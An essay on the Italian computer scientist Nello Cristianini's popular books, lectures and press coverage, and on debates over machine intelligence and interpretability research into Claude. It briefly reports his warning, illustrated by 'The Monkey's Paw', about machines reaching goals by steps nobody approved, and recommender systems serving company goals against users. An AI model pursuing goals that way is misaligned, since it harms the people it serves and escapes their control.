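# Nello Cristianini's Public Talks, Interviews and Press Commentary on AI

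## Cristianini's books, talks and audiences

Nello Cristianini is an Italian computer scientist, born in Gorizia in 1968, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of Bath in England. Other researchers know him mainly for his work on machine learning, including two textbooks on kernel methods, a family of techniques for finding patterns in data. Since 2023 he has also written four short books for general readers, which he has discussed in lectures, at festivals, on podcasts and in newspapers, more often in Italy than in Britain. He repeatedly makes three claims: machines can be intelligent without thinking as people do; a program like ChatGPT does understand something of the world, in its own way; and societies should set rules for such machines before they cause harm. He makes all three in *Meet the Academic* (Anthony, 2024), a short interview that the London School of Economics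 (LSE) published ahead of a public lecture there.

Cristianini told Anthony that he had been studying AI since he got his first computer, a Sinclair ZX80, in 1981, but his high school taught classics and his first degree was in physics. His thesis for that degree, which he began in 1995, dealt with PAC learning, a mathematical theory of when a program can learn reliably from examples. According to Festival della Mente's speaker biography, *Nello Cristianini*, he studied physics at Trieste, took a master's in London and a doctorate at Bristol, and was a professor at the University of California, Davis, and at Bristol before Bath. His classical schooling still shows in the taste for fiction that Fontanin (2024), in *L'algoritmo, la scimmia e lo specchio*, noticed in his first two popular books. She also wondered whether growing up in Gorizia, which the 1947 border divided, had made him good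 at talking to people with no scientific training.

### The four books

A few technical terms recur in the series. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. A recommender system learns from what users did before to pick which video, post or product to show each user. If customers who bought A went on to buy C and D, it shows A and D to the next buyer of C. A language model is a program trained to predict text, which can then also produce it. Fontanin retells Cristianini's description of GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind the first ChatGPT, as 96 identical modules in a row, each feeding the next. A sequence of words or word fragments goes in at one end, and the most plausible next word or fragment comes out at the other. The program adds it to the sequence and starts again.

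In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with what is now called the Turing test, a game in which a person converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is human. Fontanin, following Cristianini, says a machine passes if it fools people half the time. The $100,000 Loebner prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, had the same condition, and no program won it.

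The Bologna publisher il Mulino published *La scorciatoia* in early 2023, and the English edition, *The Shortcut*, came out the same year. In it, Cristianini asks how machines became intelligent without thinking in a human way, and how people can live alongside them. The title refers to his answer that researchers gave up reproducing human reasoning and settled for statistics. When Schiaffonati (2023, *La scorciatoia*) interviewed him for the computing magazine *Mondo Digitale*, his main examples were still YouTube and TikTok.

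ChatGPT was the main example in Cristianini's next book, *Machina sapiens. L'algoritmo che ci ha rubato il segreto della conoscenza*. According to a 2024 announcement on Heos.it, the 160-page book, priced at 15 euros, is built on Turing's question and a newer one about why language models have abilities that nobody trained them for and what else might emerge. The University of Bath dates the English edition, *Machina Sapiens*, to 19 August 2025.

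*Sovrumano* followed in 2025 and was published in English as *Superhuman* in 2026. New Italian Books' *Sovrumano. Oltre i limiti della nostra intelligenza* (2026) presents it as the last part of a trilogy, on whether machines can equal and then surpass human beings, and whether they might come to understand things that people cannot. A fourth volume, *Forma mentis*, appeared in 2026 and is about the race to decipher what goes on inside AI models. Pino Donghi reviewed it warmly for the online magazine Doppiozero.

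### Lectures, festivals, radio and the press

His early talks reached people who already attend academic lectures. The Bath Royal Literary and Scientific Institution (BRLSI) recorded one on 16 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, and put it online. Its theme was that society depends on AI but does not yet know how to trust it. The LSE lecture of 12 February 2024 was also released as a podcast. According to the summary in LSE's *The shortcut*, the lecture would address policy by explaining how old technical decisions limit what regulators can now do.

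Between the two, Paolo Traverso interviewed Cristianini on film at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, alongside a scientific meeting. FBK Magazine's *Paolo Traverso intervista Nello Cristianini* (2023) lists the topics of the nearly 35-minute conversation with their starting times. The longest part, ten minutes, covered the shortcuts and "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Cristianini uses the story to warn about machines that reach a goal by steps nobody would have approved. Regulation took up six minutes, and the role of the media about the last four.

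Most of the later talks were at Italian festivals. In 2024 he spoke at three of them within a month. On 31 August he was at the Festival della Mente in Sarzana, Liguria, where he gave the same talk twice in a cinema, at 4.50 euros a ticket, according to Festival della Mente's *Re-reading Alan Turing in the GPT era* (2024). Lombardo (2024), in *Da Alan Turing a Gpt*, previewed the talk for local readers as one of thirty events. He spoke at the Dialoghi di Trani, in Apulia, on 21 September, and gave an evening keynote in Italian at the science festival in Trieste on 27 September, listed in Trieste Next's *MACHINA SAPIENS* as lasting an hour and a quarter.

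Marchese (2024), in *Alan Turing al tempo di GPT, Cristianini*, reports some of what Cristianini told the audience in Sarzana. Cristianini said that 40% of participants in one company's experiment ten months earlier had failed to recognise the machine, as had half of the 500 volunteers in another experiment in July 2024. He concluded that machines had passed Turing's test. These figures are easy to over-read, because a failure rate for machines means little unless we know how often the same judges mistake real people for machines.

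The settings have since become more varied. On 24 August 2025 he debated AI and "the future of man" with Sergio Belardinelli, Fabio Mercorio and the theologian Paolo Benanti at the Rimini Meeting, a large annual gathering with roots in the Catholic movement Communion and Liberation. A year later he was due to discuss *Forma mentis* with the mayor of Polistena, a small town in Calabria, in a public park at ten in the evening. Spadaro (2026), in *Il prof. Nello Cristianini ospite d'eccezione a Polistena per un'importante incontro sull'IA*, announced that this would be his only stop in the region. He was also scheduled to return to Trieste Next on 25 September 2026, according to Zazoom's *Nella mente dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), which relayed the national daily *il manifesto*.

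The clearest record of Cristianini on the radio is *Meeting di Rimini 2025* (2025), a recording of the Rimini debate by Radio Radicale, a station that specialises in broadcasting and archiving public events. It is not documented whether he has also spoken on Rai or the BBC, the Italian and British public broadcasters.

Podcasts have left more of a record, including a rare account of what a host did after the conversation. In *Ci stai dicendo la verità su chi sei?*, Rielli wrote that perhaps the most urgent theme of his episode with Cristianini was whether people can understand what happens inside neural networks, the layered programs on which ChatGPT runs. He then spent an evening asking ChatGPT about it. It replied that it had no consciousness, that it could neither lie nor keep secrets, and that what it "knew" about its own workings came from its training text. Rielli objected that he could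 only take its word for this, and it agreed. These denials are weak evidence, since a model trained on descriptions of language models will tend to reproduce those descriptions whether or not they are accurate. But Rielli saw this difficulty himself, so at least one person took the point about opacity from a conversation with Cristianini and tried it out.

Newspapers have mostly covered him around an event or a new book. Capocci (2024), in *Sfide di intelligenza artificiale*, interviewed him for *il manifesto* the day before the Sarzana event. The message in the headline text was prudence, as it will take some years to learn to control this technology. Three weeks later, in *L'IA ha saputo conquistare il segreto della conoscenza*, Di Giacomo (2024) reported a more consoling message in another daily, for readers near Trani. Cristianini told Di Giacomo that people have lost nothing but are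 no longer the only ones who know the world. In 2023, Cristianini also wrote two articles on extinction risk and the European Union's AI law for *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for the public.

Some of this coverage is less independent than it looks. Heos.it introduced *Machina sapiens* with a sentence about ChatGPT doing things far beyond its creators' intentions for reasons nobody yet understands. That sentence opens Di Giacomo's interview almost word for word and appears again in the Trieste Next programme. It reads like the publisher's blurb. Cristianini also repeats himself, as people on book tours do. Within two months he told both Schiaffonati and Anthony, in nearly the same opening remark, that intelligence existed on this planet long before humans, then gave the same example of a new user arriving on YouTube. His message is easier to identify because he gave it to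 both an audience in London and the readers of an Italian computing magazine.

### How librarians and other readers took the books

Librarians have left a fuller record of how they read Cristianini's work than any other profession. On 18 June 2024 he joined a reading group run by the Italian Library Association's observatory on information literacy, where he said he admired libraries. In February 2025 Fontanin, of the University of Trieste, submitted her 18-page review of *La scorciatoia* and *Machina sapiens* to the association's journal, *AIB Studi*.

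She wants to know what the books offer for AI literacy, which she defines as knowing enough to understand, use, monitor and think critically about AI. She argues that most people need only use the tools with awareness, but librarians who hope to teach them must first learn how the tools work, and she thinks Cristianini helps with this. Her best example is that a language model produces one word at a time and then reprocesses the whole string. About 70 questionnaires from training courses suggested to her that some librarians and teachers do not know this. She expects that knowing it would make people less inclined to treat the machine as a person and warier of asking it for a bibliography and trusting the result.

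Fontanin also checked at least one of his examples. In June 2022 Cristianini had given Google Translate an English sentence about a president, a senator, a nurse and a doctor that didn't indicate anyone's sex. The Italian translation used a feminine form for the nurse and masculine forms for the other three. She ran the sentence again in January 2025 and got the same translation.

She notes that libraries are not Cristianini's subject, and she largely makes the connection to them herself. She picks up his suggestion that digitised library texts could improve the data used to train models, and his plea for a shared reality instead of news that an algorithm selects for each reader. She builds on the second to argue for libraries as neutral places with a wide range of sources and opinions. She complains that the two books leave open what happens when models train on their own output, how much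 energy each query uses, and questions of security, copyright and the protection of vulnerable people. She hoped *Sovrumano*, which il Mulino had just announced, would address some of these. Her reading is sympathetic and, as she says, personal. She applies his account of the machines and hardly argues with it, so her reading is better evidence of whether the books are clear and useful than of whether they are right.

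Other reviewers came from neighbouring fields. *Nello Cristianini, La scorciatoia* (Biagini, 2025) is a review of the first book, published in a media education journal more than two years after the book appeared. A reviewer for Fondazione Pirelli, the tyre company's cultural foundation, liked *Machina sapiens* because it offers no certainties and leaves readers to think.

The sharpest reaction came from people who know the technology. In May 2026, Attardi (2026) shared an article from *la Repubblica* about *Forma mentis* on a technology mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic of Turin, introducing it as a different point of view. Another subscriber disagreed, calling it "disinformation" presented as popular science and arguing that language models are only compressed archives of text. An angry email does not settle what the models are, but it does mean that approval from librarians and foundations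 cannot be taken as agreement among specialists.

### The Masi prize and the evidence on reach

In 2026 Cristianini received the Masi Civiltà Veneta Prize, which honours people with roots in the Venetian territories for achievements in fields from literature to business. Fondazione Masi, the foundation of the Masi winery in Valpolicella, awards the prize, which dates from 1981. The foundation said he received it because he had combined internationally recognised research with the outlook of "a true humanist", and because his work reminds people to think about the purposes and risks of science.

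According to il Giornale's *Ecco i vincitori della 45ª edizione del Premio Masi* (2026), however, the prize chiefly recognised his efforts to make the opportunities and risks of new technology understandable. The theme that year was "the courage of responsibility", and the other winners included an art collector, an oncologist and Reporters Sans Frontières. Zazoom's *Dall' intelligenza artificiale al rapporto fra cancro vino e alimentazione* (2026) carried the *Corriere del Veneto*'s item three days after the date set for the ceremony. The award from a regional jury is some evidence of his standing in north-eastern Italy, but very little evidence of how many people he has reached.

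There are few figures for Cristianini's book sales or audiences. Heos.it credits *La scorciatoia* with "success" but gives no sales figure. The daily that ran Di Giacomo's interview had a circulation of 2,294. The second sitting at Sarzana suggests that the organisers expected demand, but there are no attendance figures. The best evidence that he draws an audience is indirect. Il Mulino has published a new book of his every year since 2023, three of the four already have English editions, and Trieste Next invited him back after two years.

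Finding out whether Cristianini's listeners understood him or changed their minds would mean questioning the same people before and after a talk. Fontanin's questionnaires come closest to measuring what people know, but she collected them on training courses for librarians and teachers, not from his audiences.

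## Intelligence that does not work like human thought

Most of what Cristianini tells the public depends on his definition of intelligence, which is less demanding than most people's. *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (Cristianini, 2023), published in *The Conversation*, defines it as "the ability to do the right thing in unfamiliar situations". Later that year he explained the idea to Schiaffonati at greater length, using the example of a hen that has to cross a road, perhaps to escape a fox. The hen has a goal but no ready-made solution, and it is intelligent if it still behaves sensibly. He added a phrase that he credits to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is knowing what to do when you don't know what to do.

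Il Sussidiario's *SCIENZA&LIBRI/ La scorciatoia* sets out the conditions for intelligence that Cristianini gives in *La scorciatoia*. An intelligent agent acts in its environment and uses information from its senses to decide what to do. It needs a body, though only in the loose sense that it and its surroundings can affect each other. It needs goals, because without them no action would be better than any other, and its surroundings must be regular enough for it to anticipate what will happen. It does not need a brain, a language or consciousness. Fontanin traces the core of this account to James Albus, who in 1991 defined intelligence as a system's ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where appropriate actions are those that raise its chances of success.

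Cristianini told Schiaffonati that he starts from animals to avoid the confusion that arises when people bring up consciousness, emotions and culture. He leaves out language for a similar reason. In *Killer Application*, the philosopher Franco Berardi summarises a conversation between Cristianini and the writer Francesco D'Isa. Berardi found in it the idea that intelligence came before language and does not depend on it, because intelligence is a matter of strategy, not symbols. Anything that has to survive needs intelligence, and many things survive without words. Berardi liked the idea but complained that the two men never asked who owns AI. He also drew a much darker conclusion from the separation of intelligence from consciousness, arguing that a machine with no conscience to slow it down will be better at killing.

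In the opening chapter of *The Shortcut*, which the publisher O'Reilly previews online, Cristianini does not treat human reasoning as the standard for intelligence. He attributes intelligence to plants, ant colonies and software, and denies that there is a single general way to be intelligent or a single test for it.

### Trying the definition on five cases

Cristianini's definition of intelligence is broad enough to include animals much simpler than hens. In O'Reilly's *Finding Order in the World*, a preview of the book's third chapter, he describes the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gills when something touches them, in case a predator is biting them. After a series of similar touches, it gradually stops reacting. The slug has no theory of touch, but it counts as intelligent, at the lowest level, because it has adjusted to a regularity in its surroundings.

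It is harder to say whether a thermostat is intelligent. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, from the online AI textbook at artint.info, counts thermostats as agents, along with worms, dogs, companies and countries, and treats intelligence as a matter of degree. But Cristianini requires more than being an agent. He told Schiaffonati that intelligence shows in situations for which no solution exists in advance. A thermostat's designer decided in advance what it would do at every temperature, and even in a new house it only compares two numbers.

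A spell checker just about counts as intelligent. Fontanin explains that a typing error usually produces a string of letters that is not a word, so the program suggests common words that look similar. It can therefore correct a mistake that nobody has made before. In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), Cristianini placed the spell checker at the simple end of a range that continues through recommender systems to ChatGPT. In each case, he said, builders settled for "knowing what to do, and not knowing why".

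His favourite example is the recommender system, which meets the definition of intelligence more easily. In his usual account, YouTube or TikTok learns after a brief interaction how to get a new user to click. "The right thing" here means only whatever serves the company's chosen goal, so a system can be intelligent by this definition and still be bad for its users.

AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go in 2016, is the clearest example of intelligence that does not work like human thought. It played more games than a human could in a lifetime and beat its own creators in ways they could not explain, but it can't do anything else. Cristianini told Schiaffonati that some machines are already well beyond us at chess or Go, but that a "universal" intelligence, one that works on every problem in every environment, is impossible. His claim rules out success in a world with no regularities,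 but it does not rule out a machine that beats people at everything they do.

### The shortcuts

According to Cristianini, the failure of researchers' original plan led them to a way of building machines that can pass this test without thinking as we do. They had wanted to understand the rules of language or of human reasoning and program them in. Fontanin describes them labelling articles, adjectives and exceptions by hand, while the grammars kept growing and the results stayed weak. By the late 1980s the industry was in crisis. Cristianini told Schiaffonati that the "expert systems" of that period had produced interesting ideas, but that none of them is behind the AI in our phones.

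The solution was to use statistics in place of theory. In its announcement of Cristianini's 2024 lecture, LSE called the first statistical language models a major shortcut, the first move towards statistical AI and a sign of a new mindset among researchers. The central figure is Frederick Jelinek, who joined IBM's speech recognition group in 1972. Fontanin explains that Jelinek had experience reconstructing messages garbled by noise. It helps to know which words are likely to come next, and a program can learn this by counting. Jelinek replaced the linguists' descriptions with tables of hundreds of thousands of numbers, which the machine filled in by itself. He is famous for the quip "Whenever I fire a linguist, our systems performance goes up". Cristianini dates it to the early 1990s, though Jelinek could not remember when he had said it. Jelinek later published his comments and apologies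 under the title *Some of my best friends are linguists*.

An invented example shows what such a table does. Suppose that "the cat" occurs ten times in a collection of texts, and that the next word is "sat" six times, "slept" three times and "flew" once. The program estimates the probability of each next word with a division:

P(word | "the cat") = count("the cat" + word) / count("the cat")

This gives 0.6 for "sat", 0.3 for "slept" and 0.1 for "flew". If a recording is too noisy to tell whether the speaker said "slept" or "flew", the program picks "slept" because it is three times as likely, without having been told that cats cannot fly.

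"Purred" never followed "the cat" in these texts, so the table gives it an estimated probability of zero, and longer runs of words are more often missing from the table altogether. This is a serious weakness by Cristianini's definition, since intelligence is supposed to show in new situations. Modern language models also estimate the probability of the next word, but they use neural networks instead of a table of counts. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The network also represents each word as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where related words lie close together. It can then use what it has learned about kittens to predict words about cats, even in a sentence that nobody has written before.

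Statistical methods need examples, and paying people to produce them would have been expensive. Cristianini told Schiaffonati that one could imagine recruiting legions of teachers to train the machines, but researchers preferred to reuse data that already existed "in nature", above all on the web. The practice was already common by 2009, when three Google researchers published *The unreasonable effectiveness of data*, which Fontanin treats as its manifesto.

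To find out what users want, a company could ask them to describe their ideal video on a form, but it is easier to watch what they choose and learn from that. Amazon did this with its recommender system, Amabot. According to Fontanin, it cost less and earned more than the company's human reviewers, who soon lost their jobs. Workers placed an angry notice in the *Seattle Weekly* predicting that flesh and blood would win, but she says they have been wrong so far. In *AI Bias from the Wild*, a set of slides from his years at Bristol, Cristianini wrote that human participants provide the "secret sauce" of current AI, because every choice of a video, a hashtag or a friend teaches the machine something. But a click only records what someone picked from the available options, which may not be what they would have asked for.

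This is a little too neat as history. Each shortcut seems to solve a problem that the last one created, yet Cristianini traces the expression "implicit feedback", the technical name for learning from what users do, to a 1992 project on filtering email, long before the web became the usual source of training data. I would read the sequence as an explanation of how the parts fit together, not as a timeline. He had already told a version of it in AIhub's *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence* (2020), where he stressed that methods that are harmless in one domain can cause trouble in another. A bad guess by a program that filters job applications can do harm that a spell checker's bad guess does not.

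A more basic objection to doing without theory is that the more data you have, the more correlations you will find, even if the data are random. Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, cites this 2016 result by the computer scientists Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo in *Strolling through informatics #19* (2025). He concludes that a correlation found without a theory to guide the search has no intrinsic meaning, and that machines can enrich the scientific method but never replace it.

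This is a good argument against treating any pattern in a large dataset as a discovery. It does less damage to the engineering, because a spell checker or a language model has to predict text it has not seen, and patterns that arose by chance will mostly fail there. Cristianini doesn't claim that theory is finished. When Schiaffonati asked him, he responded by asking whether theory is just an aesthetic need of our species or has value in itself, if machines can predict and control the world without understanding it. He also knows that patterns can break, and in *La scorciatoia* he quotes Bertrand Russell's story of the man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck.

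### From the methods to "alien intelligence"

The subtitle of *The Shortcut* is *Why Intelligent Machines Do Not Think Like Us*, and most of the argument for it is historical. Engineers tried to copy human reasoning but could not make it work well enough. They then built systems that find statistical patterns, and kept whatever predicted well, whether or not it resembled human thought. These systems learn from more games or books than any person could play or read, and their makers define their goals by something measurable, such as clicks. Cristianini concludes that they behave intelligently by means unlike ours.

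I think the premises are sound, but they don't establish that the machines think differently from us. Machines that nobody designed to think like us could still have ended up doing so, just as bats and birds both fly though neither copied the other. Settling the question requires looking inside the trained system. Doppiozero reports that in *Forma mentis* Cristianini himself describes a language model that finds a state capital by way of an intermediate step, much as a person might.

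The argument is also stronger for recommender systems than for chatbots, which learn from human writing and may pick up human habits of thought from it. In the epilogue of *The Shortcut*, also previewed by O'Reilly, Cristianini compares intelligent machines to garden snails and says that we cannot understand them or argue with them. The comparison fits YouTube well enough but fits ChatGPT less well, since many people were already arguing with it when the book came out in March 2023.

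In practice, human motives are a poor guide to what a machine will do. Cristianini told Schiaffonati to picture YouTube as an entity with its own goals and methods and certain information to work with, and to think of such agents as "alien", like the grasshoppers or snails in the garden. If YouTube keeps showing gloomy videos to a gloomy user, it is better to ask what its makers rewarded it for and what it has learned from earlier clicks than to look for cruelty or sympathy.

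Machines could still reason or understand in ways that differ from human thought, and Cristianini has since argued that language models do understand in their own way. In the *Conversation* article he wrote that we should not necessarily expect machine intelligence to become conscious.

The word "alien" is risky for Cristianini because he wants to keep consciousness out of the discussion. Cappelletti (2023), in *Interview with Nello Cristianini*, quotes him as using "alien intelligence" for "forms of cognition and consciousness that deviate from human paradigms". The interview appeared in RED-EYE, an online magazine that covers fashion, gaming and the metaverse, and the wording sounds more like the magazine's than his. It conflicts with the *Conversation* article from five months earlier and with what he told Schiaffonati two months later. He gives his usual definition elsewhere in the same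 interview.

### Is "intelligence" the wrong word?

Some Italian scholars would drop the word "intelligence" altogether. In *Dall'Intelligenza artificiale alla comunicazione artificiale*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2021) proposed the term "artificial communication". *Artificial or mechanical, that's the question* (Nardelli, 2024) makes the case in more detail but does not mention Cristianini.

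Nardelli argues that in "artificial heart" the adjective tells us what the thing is made of and the noun tells us what it does, so people hear "artificial intelligence" as real human intelligence made of something else. We do call dogs and horses intelligent, but in his view we only mean that they behaved "as if" they were people. Seeing the animal stops us from taking this literally, whereas with a computer program we see nothing to remind us. A program also lacks the bodily, emotional and artistic sides of what we call intelligence in people. He would prefer "mechanical intelligence", arguing that a submarine is better described as a mechanical fish than as an artificial one. He admits that a name in use for 70 years will be hard to change, and suggests that "machine intelligence", which Turing used, would at least be an improvement.

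Cristianini's definition of intelligence as doing the right thing in unfamiliar situations allows a direct reply. By this definition, the hen that escapes the fox is intelligent in the ordinary sense, rather than behaving "as if" it were a person, and so is a machine that passes the same test. Human intelligence becomes one case among many, accompanied by a body, emotions and art, rather than the original that the others imitate. Nardelli's term "mechanical" also has a drawback. He chose it partly to suggest a purely logical process, which describes the failed expert systems better than the statistical ones that replaced them.

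Cristianini and Nardelli agree on more than their vocabulary suggests, since Nardelli also says that these machines work in a way "alien to our human nature". They disagree about whether a scientist may take an everyday word and give it a narrower, testable meaning. Nardelli had this argument with another computer scientist, Giuseppe Attardi, in a May 2026 mailing-list thread about the "sense" of words (Nardelli, Attardi and others (2026), in *Una visione realistica dell’Intelligenza Artificiale*). Attardi held that science can only discuss what it can measure, observe and test, and challenged Nardelli to offer a better working definition. Nardelli answered that he had none, but that a model of a human ability should not have the same name as the ability.

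For research, I side with Attardi, because a definition that distinguishes thermostats from spell checkers is more useful than one that only fits people. Talking to the public is different because listeners already have their own meaning of "intelligence". Cristianini had told his readers plainly that intelligence does not imply consciousness, but RED-EYE still printed the two together.

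## ChatGPT and whether machines understand

In 2023 Cristianini still described machines that predict the world without understanding it. By the summer of 2024 he was telling Italian audiences that language models do understand something, in their own way. He has held that view since, but the evidence he offers for it has changed.

Before the Sarzana lecture, Cristianini told Lombardo that a computer in 1950 was a wall of metal and valves with no screen or keyboard, and that Turing suggested such a machine might one day think. Turing also expected it to do so by learning, which is roughly how ChatGPT came about. Cristianini said the lecture would be about history and scientific literature, and would compare Turing's last articles with the present.

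He also told Lombardo that Turing had correctly predicted how people would come to use words like "intelligence" and "understanding". This gives Turing too much credit. *Turing alle spalle* (Donghi, 2024) quotes his forecast that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but Italian computer scientists still disagreed about whether machines think in May 2026. Cristianini was more careful less than a month after the Lombardo interview, when he told Di Giacomo that Turing's prediction about conversation had come true and the others were perhaps still open.

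Di Giacomo asked about the subtitle of *Machina sapiens*, which calls ChatGPT the algorithm that stole the secret of knowledge from us. Cristianini amended it, saying the algorithm had only taken our monopoly. He said its understanding has no consciousness and differs from ours, but is still a kind of understanding because it produces valid solutions to the same problems.

That standard is easy to meet, since a pocket calculator also produces valid solutions. In the same interview he gave better evidence, a study in which Anthropic found something like a symbol for the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of its Claude models. It became active whenever a text in any of several languages mentioned the bridge or a picture showed it. (Cristianini dated the study to July and called the model Claude 2, but Anthropic published it in May and the model was Claude 3 Sonnet.) He added that it would take time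 to find out how these machines see the world.

### How a program could learn about the world from text

Cristianini opens *Machina sapiens* by admitting that he does not know how ChatGPT really works and that nobody does yet. Donghi sets out the distinction between agent, model and algorithm on which the rest of the book depends. ChatGPT is the agent, which acts. GPT-3 is the model of the world that the agent uses, and the Transformer is the algorithm that built the model from experience. Google researchers presented the Transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate. Its "attention" mechanism identifies which other words in a sentence matter for translating a given one.

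In 2018 OpenAI trained a Transformer on an exercise more general than translation, resembling the cloze test in which psychologists ask a person to fill the gap in a sentence such as "The Earth orbits around the …". Grammar narrows the choice to a noun, but choosing the right noun requires a fact about astronomy. OpenAI found that what the program learned from this one exercise carried over to other tasks, for which developers would normally have needed expensive examples. Cristianini told Di Giacomo that the researchers of 2017, who were working on translation, had not expected a mechanism that could reason about mathematics within seven years.

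Cristianini argues that texts describe the world, so a program that gets better at predicting them is likely to pick up regularities in what they describe. In the book, he wonders whether the line between understanding language and understanding the world is arbitrary, and whether another kind of mind might draw it elsewhere.

The weak point in this argument is the word "likely", because a program could also complete the sentence with "Sun" just because the two words often occur close together. The finished sentence would be the same either way, so telling the difference requires testing the program with questions it cannot have seen or looking inside it. Cristianini's third book is mostly about testing, and his fourth is about looking inside.

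### Sovrumano and the reply "yes, but"

*Sovrumano* asks whether a machine can be more intelligent than a human. Cristianini told Feltri (2025), in *Where Artificial Intelligence Has Already Surpassed Us*, that this is a matter of measurement, and that a kind of "machine psychometrics" already exists, in which examiners give people and machines the same tests and record when the machines catch up.

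The book's main example is image recognition. In 2012 a program called AlexNet correctly classified 83.6% of the pictures in an annual competition, almost ten points better than the previous year's winner. Two years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy classified 1,500 of the pictures himself and scored 94.9%. Programs beat his score within a year and reached 97.5% by 2017. Donghi (2025), in *La superintelligenza artificiale*, summarises the pattern as overtaking, disbelief and then a widening lead. The human standard was one person's score, so the first overtaking was less certain than it sounds, though the later scores leave less room for doubt.

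In this book, Cristianini argues against people who answer every such result with "yes, but". Turing had met such people by 1950 and listed the things they said a machine would never do, including using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. Examiners have since turned some of these into tests. In the list of results that Donghi quotes, language comprehension is marked "passed".

A high score on a comprehension test does not show how the machine achieved it, and calling the test "comprehension" does not change that. But people who deny that machines understand should also say what would count as understanding. Cristianini told Feltri that people should identify now what machines will never do, which he half-jokingly calls "the residue", and should stop declaring themselves unbeatable without being able to say why. He expects people and machines each to have abilities the other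 lacks, and compares this to his cat, who will never grasp quantum mechanics but hears the postman before he does.

### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

*Forma mentis* is about people who try to read what goes on inside the models. According to Donghi (2026), in *Verso un'etologia dell'IA*, *Forma mentis* starts from a problem set at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The problem introduced the term "sunny" for a line not parallel to any of three given lines. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind picked up the concept and used it in a proof, but Cristianini writes that nobody knew how they did it.

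Researchers do know something about how a language model produced its answer in the Dallas example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

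The neurons in such a network are hard to interpret because each one is involved in many unrelated tasks. The team therefore built a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million "features", units that more often represent one recognisable concept. They traced which features activated which others and grouped the related ones by hand. In the resulting diagram, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

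The diagram describes the imitation, so the team then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence to find the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Memorising an ending for the Dallas sentence would not by itself explain that answer.

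Cristianini retells the swap correctly and calls it a simple form of reasoning rather than looking something up in a table. But in the passage Donghi quotes, he leaves out part of the finding. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside the two steps, so Claude was reasoning and remembering at the same time.

The researchers' method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They are also Anthropic employees describing an Anthropic product. Despite these limits, one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that models *only* repeat what they have read. But the paper doesn't establish how often Claude reasons in this way.

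This kind of research is still at an early stage. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team soon turned to more practical goals, as its leader explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Lindsey and colleagues compared their tools to a microscope, whose view is limited, and called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it is still looking for the right concepts. They hoped the limits they had run into would guide later work. The race that *Forma mentis* describes has so far produced useful tools, but not yet an explanation.

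### The bat

Cristianini presented the book's argument in an article in *la Repubblica* on 12 May 2026. Members of Nexa, the mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic of Turin, argued about it the same day. *Re: Forma mentis* (Karlessi and Pievatolo, 2026) quotes the article's beginning and end.

Cristianini argues that people who call a language model a statistical system that predicts the next word are saying something true, but almost refusing to explain it. In his opening example, he compares them to a biologist who is asked how a bat catches up to a thousand mosquitoes an hour in total darkness, and answers that the bat is trying to obtain energy. A mouse is hungry too, but catches none. An ethologist, someone who studies animal behaviour, gives the explanation the questioner wanted by describing the bat's sonar, its wings and the brain that turns echoes into rapid movements.

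Maria Chiara Pievatolo, one of the list's members, replied that Cristianini had mixed up two kinds of explanation. "It seeks energy" gives the bat's purpose, while "It predicts the next word" describes how the model works, and Cristianini calls it a mechanism in the sentence he objects to. She wrote that it may be a vague or mistaken account of the mechanism, but that does not make it a statement of purpose.

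She is right about the wording. The argument still works without the contrast between purpose and mechanism, but it needs the mouse, because hunger is common to both animals and so cannot explain what only one of them can do. Word prediction fails as an explanation for the same reason. Jelinek's tables of word counts predicted the next word, and so does Claude, but the tables could not get from Dallas to Sacramento by way of California. Something that Claude has and the tables lack must explain the difference.

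In another example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line, and it used them in composing that line. Knowing that Claude produced one word at a time would not have led anyone to expect a plan. The team found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.

### Is a language model an archive?

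Giacomo Tesio, the subscriber who called the article disinformation, rejected even the statistical description. In his view, the models are archives of text compressed with some loss, like a photograph saved as a JPEG. A prompt that resembles part of the archive makes the program decompress an approximation of that part. When the result is wrong, people call it a hallucination. He considered this explanation simple and complete.

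It is closer to the description he rejected than he allowed. Since the work of Claude Shannon in the 1940s, engineers have known that prediction and compression are two sides of the same problem. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability P, an efficient code can store that word in about

log₂(1/P) bits.

A word with a probability of 0.3 takes about 1.7 bits to encode, and one with a probability of 0.9 takes only about 0.15, so better prediction makes the file smaller. A compressor can also store rules instead of pieces of the original. The most compact way to store a million correct sums is to store the rule for addition, and a program that has the rule can also do sums that were never in the file. A model described as a compressed archive could therefore have stored sentences, rules or some of each, and the Dallas experiment was designed to find out which.

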